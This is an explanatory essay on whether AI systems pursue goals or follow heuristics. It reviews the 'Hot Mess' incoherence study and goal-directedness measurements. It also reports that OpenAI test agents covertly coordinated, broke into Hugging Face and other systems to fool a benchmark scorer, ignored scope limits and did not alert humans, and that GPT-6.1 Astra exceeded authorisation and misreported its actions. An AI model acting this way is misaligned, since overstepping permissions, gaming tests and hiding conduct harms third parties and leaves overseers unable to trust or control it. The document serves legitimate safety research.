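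Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputed the same premise in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that the pessimistic argument depends on an implicit assumption that an AI will pursue one narrow goal in a clean, consequentialist way. In his account, models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personas from the text they first learn from. Later training mostly selects among these, and it can also teach a model how to carry out its tasks, so the model need not derive its methods from its goal alone. Amodei still thought that models could become dangerous in other ways, for example by imitating stories about AI rebellions or taking moral ideas to extremes.

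One critic replied that none of this matters much, because consequentialism is so powerful that its lessons apply however a particular AI works. A defender of Amodei's view cited research on expertise, which suggests that in established fields novices reason from consequences and make mistakes, while experts immediately see what to do because practice has shaped their thinking. The critic answered that the better examples are fierce, open-ended contests with no fixed limits on time or resources. The chess engine Leela is some evidence for both views, since it plays superbly without tree search and much better with it, but it is not evidence that adding search gives a system bad goals.

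Amodei's reply is also in tension with Ngo's. Ngo hoped that AI would lack the human drive for power because it had not been through human evolution. But if models absorb human motives from text, they may absorb ambition along with kindness, and the outcome depends on which of these later training strengthens. Both men could be partly right, but a developer cannot rely on both replies for the same motive.

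### Danger without forecasts

A system can do great harm without forecasting anything. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs following fairly simple rules helped push US share prices down by several per cent within minutes, though none had a crash as its goal. The fall in one important market stopped after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. The programs' rules included no way to get around a pause, whereas a planner intent on lowering prices might have moved to another market or waited.

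People can also supply the goal. Shah suggested in a draft that narrow AI could save the world but not destroy it, because humans would carry out only the good plans. Ngo replied that plenty of humans would be willing to use narrow systems in ways that could destroy the world. A network that had only learned which changes make a virus spread faster could be useful to such a person without having any goals of its own.

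Amortised planning, where the planning is done in advance and stored as rules, makes it harder to distinguish a system that plans from one that only follows heuristics. If a dispatcher with bad intentions has already worked out what to do at every likely roadblock, a driver who only follows the dispatcher's rules will get round most of them. To stop him, the police would have to find an obstacle that the dispatcher did not foresee. A network could learn similar rules without anyone intending it to, if training rewarded it for getting past attempts to block it.

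Soares's view that shallow systems are too weak to destroy the world is plausible for a system working alone against people who respond. It is less plausible if a determined group uses the system, or if the harm is complete before anyone can respond.

### What depends on the dispute

However a network arrives at a dangerous design, it is worth controlling misuse, checking plans before anyone carries them out, and limiting which machines and accounts an AI can use. Instrumental convergence is another reason for these measures, but they would be justified without it.

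The value of testing depends more on how a system plans. A system of shallow heuristics is likely to fail clumsily when conditions change, and blocking one harmful route may be enough to stop it. A system that forecasts can look for another route. If it also has an aim its developers did not intend, it may behave well in tests because that serves the aim. Good test results would then be much weaker evidence of safety, and developers would have more need to examine the system's internal calculations.

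The dispute also affects research priorities. Soares said in 2021 that he put almost none of his effort into aligning shallow systems, because he expected the real difficulties to begin after a phase shift. Someone who expects heuristics to deepen gradually has more reason to study today's models, since later ones should resemble them. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world. But it argues that even mildly different accounts of how this would happen call for substantially different research and policies. The book's proposal to strictly monitor computer chips is easier to justify if danger could arrive with little warning. If danger builds up over several generations of AI, governments have more chance to learn from the earlier ones and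 tighten the rules as they go.

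## Whether AI failures look like the pursuit of a goal

A system that reasons towards an outcome nobody intended should go wrong in the same direction each time. The failures of a system made of heuristics should scatter, because different rules may determine its behaviour on different attempts. Neither expectation is certain, since a faulty rule can produce the same error every time, and a system that plans with a vague model of its situation may fail differently on each attempt. Knowing whether AI failures mostly repeat or mostly scatter would still be useful, and researchers have begun to measure this.

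The idea behind the best-known measurement comes from an essay by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023). He argued that the usual fear of misaligned AI assumes a superintelligent system would be "supercoherent", narrowly pursuing one wrong goal. He pointed out that people, the cleverest creatures we know, are "a hot mess" of shifting and self-defeating aims. He also ran a small survey. Four people listed 60 machine-learning models, living things, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by coherence. Entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence.

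These are only the impressions of 11 people. One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of the later research, accepts that Google is less coherent, though more capable, than when it had fewer than ten employees. But this has not stopped Google from making money, so an organisation can be incoherent in this sense and still pursue a goal very effectively.

### Splitting an error in two

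Sohl-Dickstein and others then looked for the same pattern in language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had each model attempt the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the model's answers spread around their average. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the error, so it ranges from 0, when every error is the same, to 1, when the errors have no consistent direction.

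Suppose three drivers each make two deliveries to a hospital and should stop exactly at the door. Positive numbers are metres past the door and negative numbers are metres short of it.

| Driver | Stops | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 and 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| Second | −3 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Third | 1 and 5 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

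The first two drivers have the same error, but only the first behaves as if she were aiming at the wrong spot. For multiple-choice questions, the same calculation uses the probability of each answer instead of a distance in metres.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

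The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Hard questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer-than-average attempts were much more incoherent than shorter ones but about equally accurate.

Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it much more, because the average of ten independent attempts has a tenth of the variance of a single attempt. An agent cannot average its attempts this way once it has taken an irreversible action, such as deleting a file.

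In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. This is a small-scale example of amortised planning. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Shah's summary had made a similar point about plans that drift off course.

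Hägele and colleagues concluded that the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also argued that networks which optimise a fixed objective are a tiny fraction of all possible networks, so getting one should take considerable effort. Such networks are rare, but so are networks that play grandmaster chess, and training produces those. Developers are also putting considerable effort into building systems that reliably finish long tasks.

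### What a wrong answer says about goals

Critics' first objection was to measuring incoherence as a ratio, the share of a model's error that comes from variance. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model is rarely wrong, but it counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. By the same measure, a rock counts as perfectly coherent because it does the same thing every time.

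If a model gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer to a question, its incoherence by one of Hägele and colleagues' formulas equals its success rate. When its success rate improves from 50% to 90%, its incoherence also rises from 50% to 90%. This effect doesn't explain why incoherence rises with reasoning length, because the models were less accurate on the questions that took them longest. A likelier explanation is that they guess on those questions and have firmer misconceptions about some of the questions that take less reasoning.

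If the models are guessing, the results may be weak evidence about their goals. A student who guesses at half of a chemistry exam can still have a steady plan to become a doctor, because her scattered answers only reflect gaps in her knowledge. The safety questions come closer to testing goals. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, though Hägele and colleagues chose this as one of the most variable examples. Even a consistent answer would only be a statement about what the model would do.

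The critique also says that the study more or less assumes there are no deceptive schemers. A system that hid an unwanted aim during tests would answer the questions correctly, so the aim would not appear in its errors. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the results also fit a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the models tested. If so, the results cannot support a conclusion about those models.

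Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, so they saw no meaningful gap between what the tasks rewarded and what people wanted. They pointed out this important limit themselves, and worried that where such a gap exists, it could come to cause most of the errors that more capable models make. A model that consistently pursues a high score when its developers wanted honest work would fail in this way.

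### Ability that models leave unused

A model might also fail because it does not try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities towards a goal that someone gives them. Rohin Shah was one of the researchers. Their score compares what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

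goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a model has to pick the two blocks that make the tallest tower. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement is slightly wrong, so a careful builder measures several times. Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm tall. Towers built from random pairs average 16 cm. If the model can measure well enough to average 17.8 cm but its towers average 17.2 cm, it has achieved 1.2 cm of a possible 1.8 cm gain over random choice, for a score of 67%.

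Everitt and colleagues tested each of a model's skills separately, then simulated how well the model would do on the whole task if it used every skill fully. Unlike the measure MacDermott and colleagues had proposed, this method separates a lack of effort from a lack of ability.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Encouraging them in the prompt helped only somewhat. The study left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their own actions, so the findings may not apply to the more persistent agents that came later.

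These results make it harder to interpret bias as evidence of a wrong goal. A model that takes too few measurements every time fails consistently, but shows no sign of pursuing a different goal. Models also leave some of their ability unused, which is some evidence against the view that a capable system will do whatever a goal requires. Everitt and colleagues add that partial goal-directedness is sometimes desirable, since making money is a good aim but does not justify fraud.

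In another test, a tower fell partway through and the model could start again or give up. Everitt and colleagues treated starting again as a sign of goal-directedness, but warned that a model that keeps measuring the same block may be stuck in a loop. Persistence alone therefore does not show whether a system is pursuing a goal.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed more interested in how the automated scorer worked. Its three investigators, one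 of them from the research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and chains of thought.

The benchmark asked each agent to break into a piece of software through one specific weakness and retrieve some data as proof. Its makers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. Agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and within hours they had worked out what the proof would be. They could have passed by submitting it, because OpenAI was not checking how they had obtained it. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed the scorer would run such a check, so they spent the following days trying to fool it.

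The messages began on 8 July, and Hugging Face shut the last agents out on 13 July. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR had AI systems read the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
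| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what they might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents divided up the work. One agent that was running out of time passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task, which then handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. One that believed it had already lost its chance wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

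Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. "However task impossible, peers doing it," one reasoned. "We should continue." One agent declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it would be social engineering. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was happening, but none did.

The split between bias and variance is very different here from the split on test questions. Of 533 agents already exchanging messages when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. If joining counts as 1 and staying out, as OpenAI would have wanted, counts as 0, the error is 0.9, the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is 0.09, so the incoherence is only 10%. But the agents were not independent attempts, because they read one another's messages and about 95% of those involved ran on the same internal research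 model.

METR's account has several weaknesses. The investigators relied on AI systems that made mistakes and sometimes took on the point of view of the agents they were reading about. They also had no time to check the table of reasons closely. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that any removal important to the conclusions is noted there. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

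### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of a task

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists systems besides Hugging Face's that OpenAI's agents broke into, including Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, another OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot on 20 September during training that was supposed to be offline.

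On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

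The same model had become less "lazy", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* gives no figures for either change, but reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. This is the problem Everitt and colleagues had described, since a model that uses more of its ability to finish a task may also use it in ways nobody allowed.

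The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the earlier GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks with OpenAI's usual safeguards off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed an unauthorised attack by tampering with software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because it seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. AISI noted that the model might have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

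If a completed attack counts as 1 and no attack as 0, Astra's incoherence in these tests is about 71%. Yet within a single run, it sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts, which only makes sense as part of a longer effort. Incoherence measures how much a model's behaviour varies between attempts, not whether the steps within one attempt serve the same goal, and one well-organised attack can do serious harm even if the next 99 runs are harmless.

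### A goal or a habit of persisting

Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view can find a lot of support in these incidents. The agents at Hugging Face started with different tasks, met many obstacles and kept returning to the same aim, which is close to what Soares means by wanting something. They also sought login details and equipment that might be useful later, as one would expect from instrumental convergence. In their written reasoning, they sometimes explicitly weighed outcomes. For example, one agent called off an experiment after estimating that it would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin the agent's own submission more than 20% of the time.

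Someone who doubts that view can point out that the agents overlooked the easiest way to pass. Many joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help. They announced patterns in system failures that further failures soon disproved, and some crashed their own runs. But planners with mistaken beliefs about their situation would also do much of this. Given the agents' false belief about the scorer, it made sense to try to learn how it worked.

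The agents were trying to get a passing score, which is very close to what their training presumably rewarded, and nobody found signs of a longer-term goal. The attack therefore looks like the result of a badly specified objective, which Hägele and colleagues worried about. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it "a major warning shot". A commenter there offers a simpler reading, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that hiding information or influencing the scorer helped it do so.

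Learned habits of persisting and of helping other agents could have produced much of the same behaviour in July. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for finishing tasks, which could teach it a rule such as "if one way is blocked, try another" that it follows whether or not the result is worth having. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so they had time to learn that such boards help. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in some kinds of training.

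Reading more transcripts is unlikely to settle the question. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the evidence for deliberate scheming as limited, often anecdotal, and hard to interpret without clear hypotheses and controls. A controlled experiment would have to change only the value of the outcome.

Psychologists do this with animals in a test called instrumental devaluation, which Everitt and colleagues mention. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then lets it eat until it is full and gives it the lever again. If the rat was pressing to get food, it should now press less. If it presses as much as before, the pressing has become a habit.

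Researchers could run a similar test on AI agents in a sealed simulation. They would give all the agents the same impossible task and the same opportunity to attack an outside system. They would tell half the agents that they had already passed and that nothing more they did could affect any score, including other agents'. If 90% of the uninformed agents attacked but only 5% of the informed ones did, the agents would be attacking for the sake of the score. If the figures were 90% and 85%, persistence would be the better explanation. The agents would have to believe the message, and it should not resemble any signal they had been trained to stop at, since stopping could be a habit too.

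Two events in July come close to this test, but they suggest different answers. The coordinating agent seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face when the break-in turned up nothing about its target, as a planner would, though its record ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of time. Agents that thought they had ruined their own chances kept working, which could be habit or could mean they also aimed to help the others.

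Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the experiment with the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to research. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents involved, is still in public use, so researchers could start with that model.
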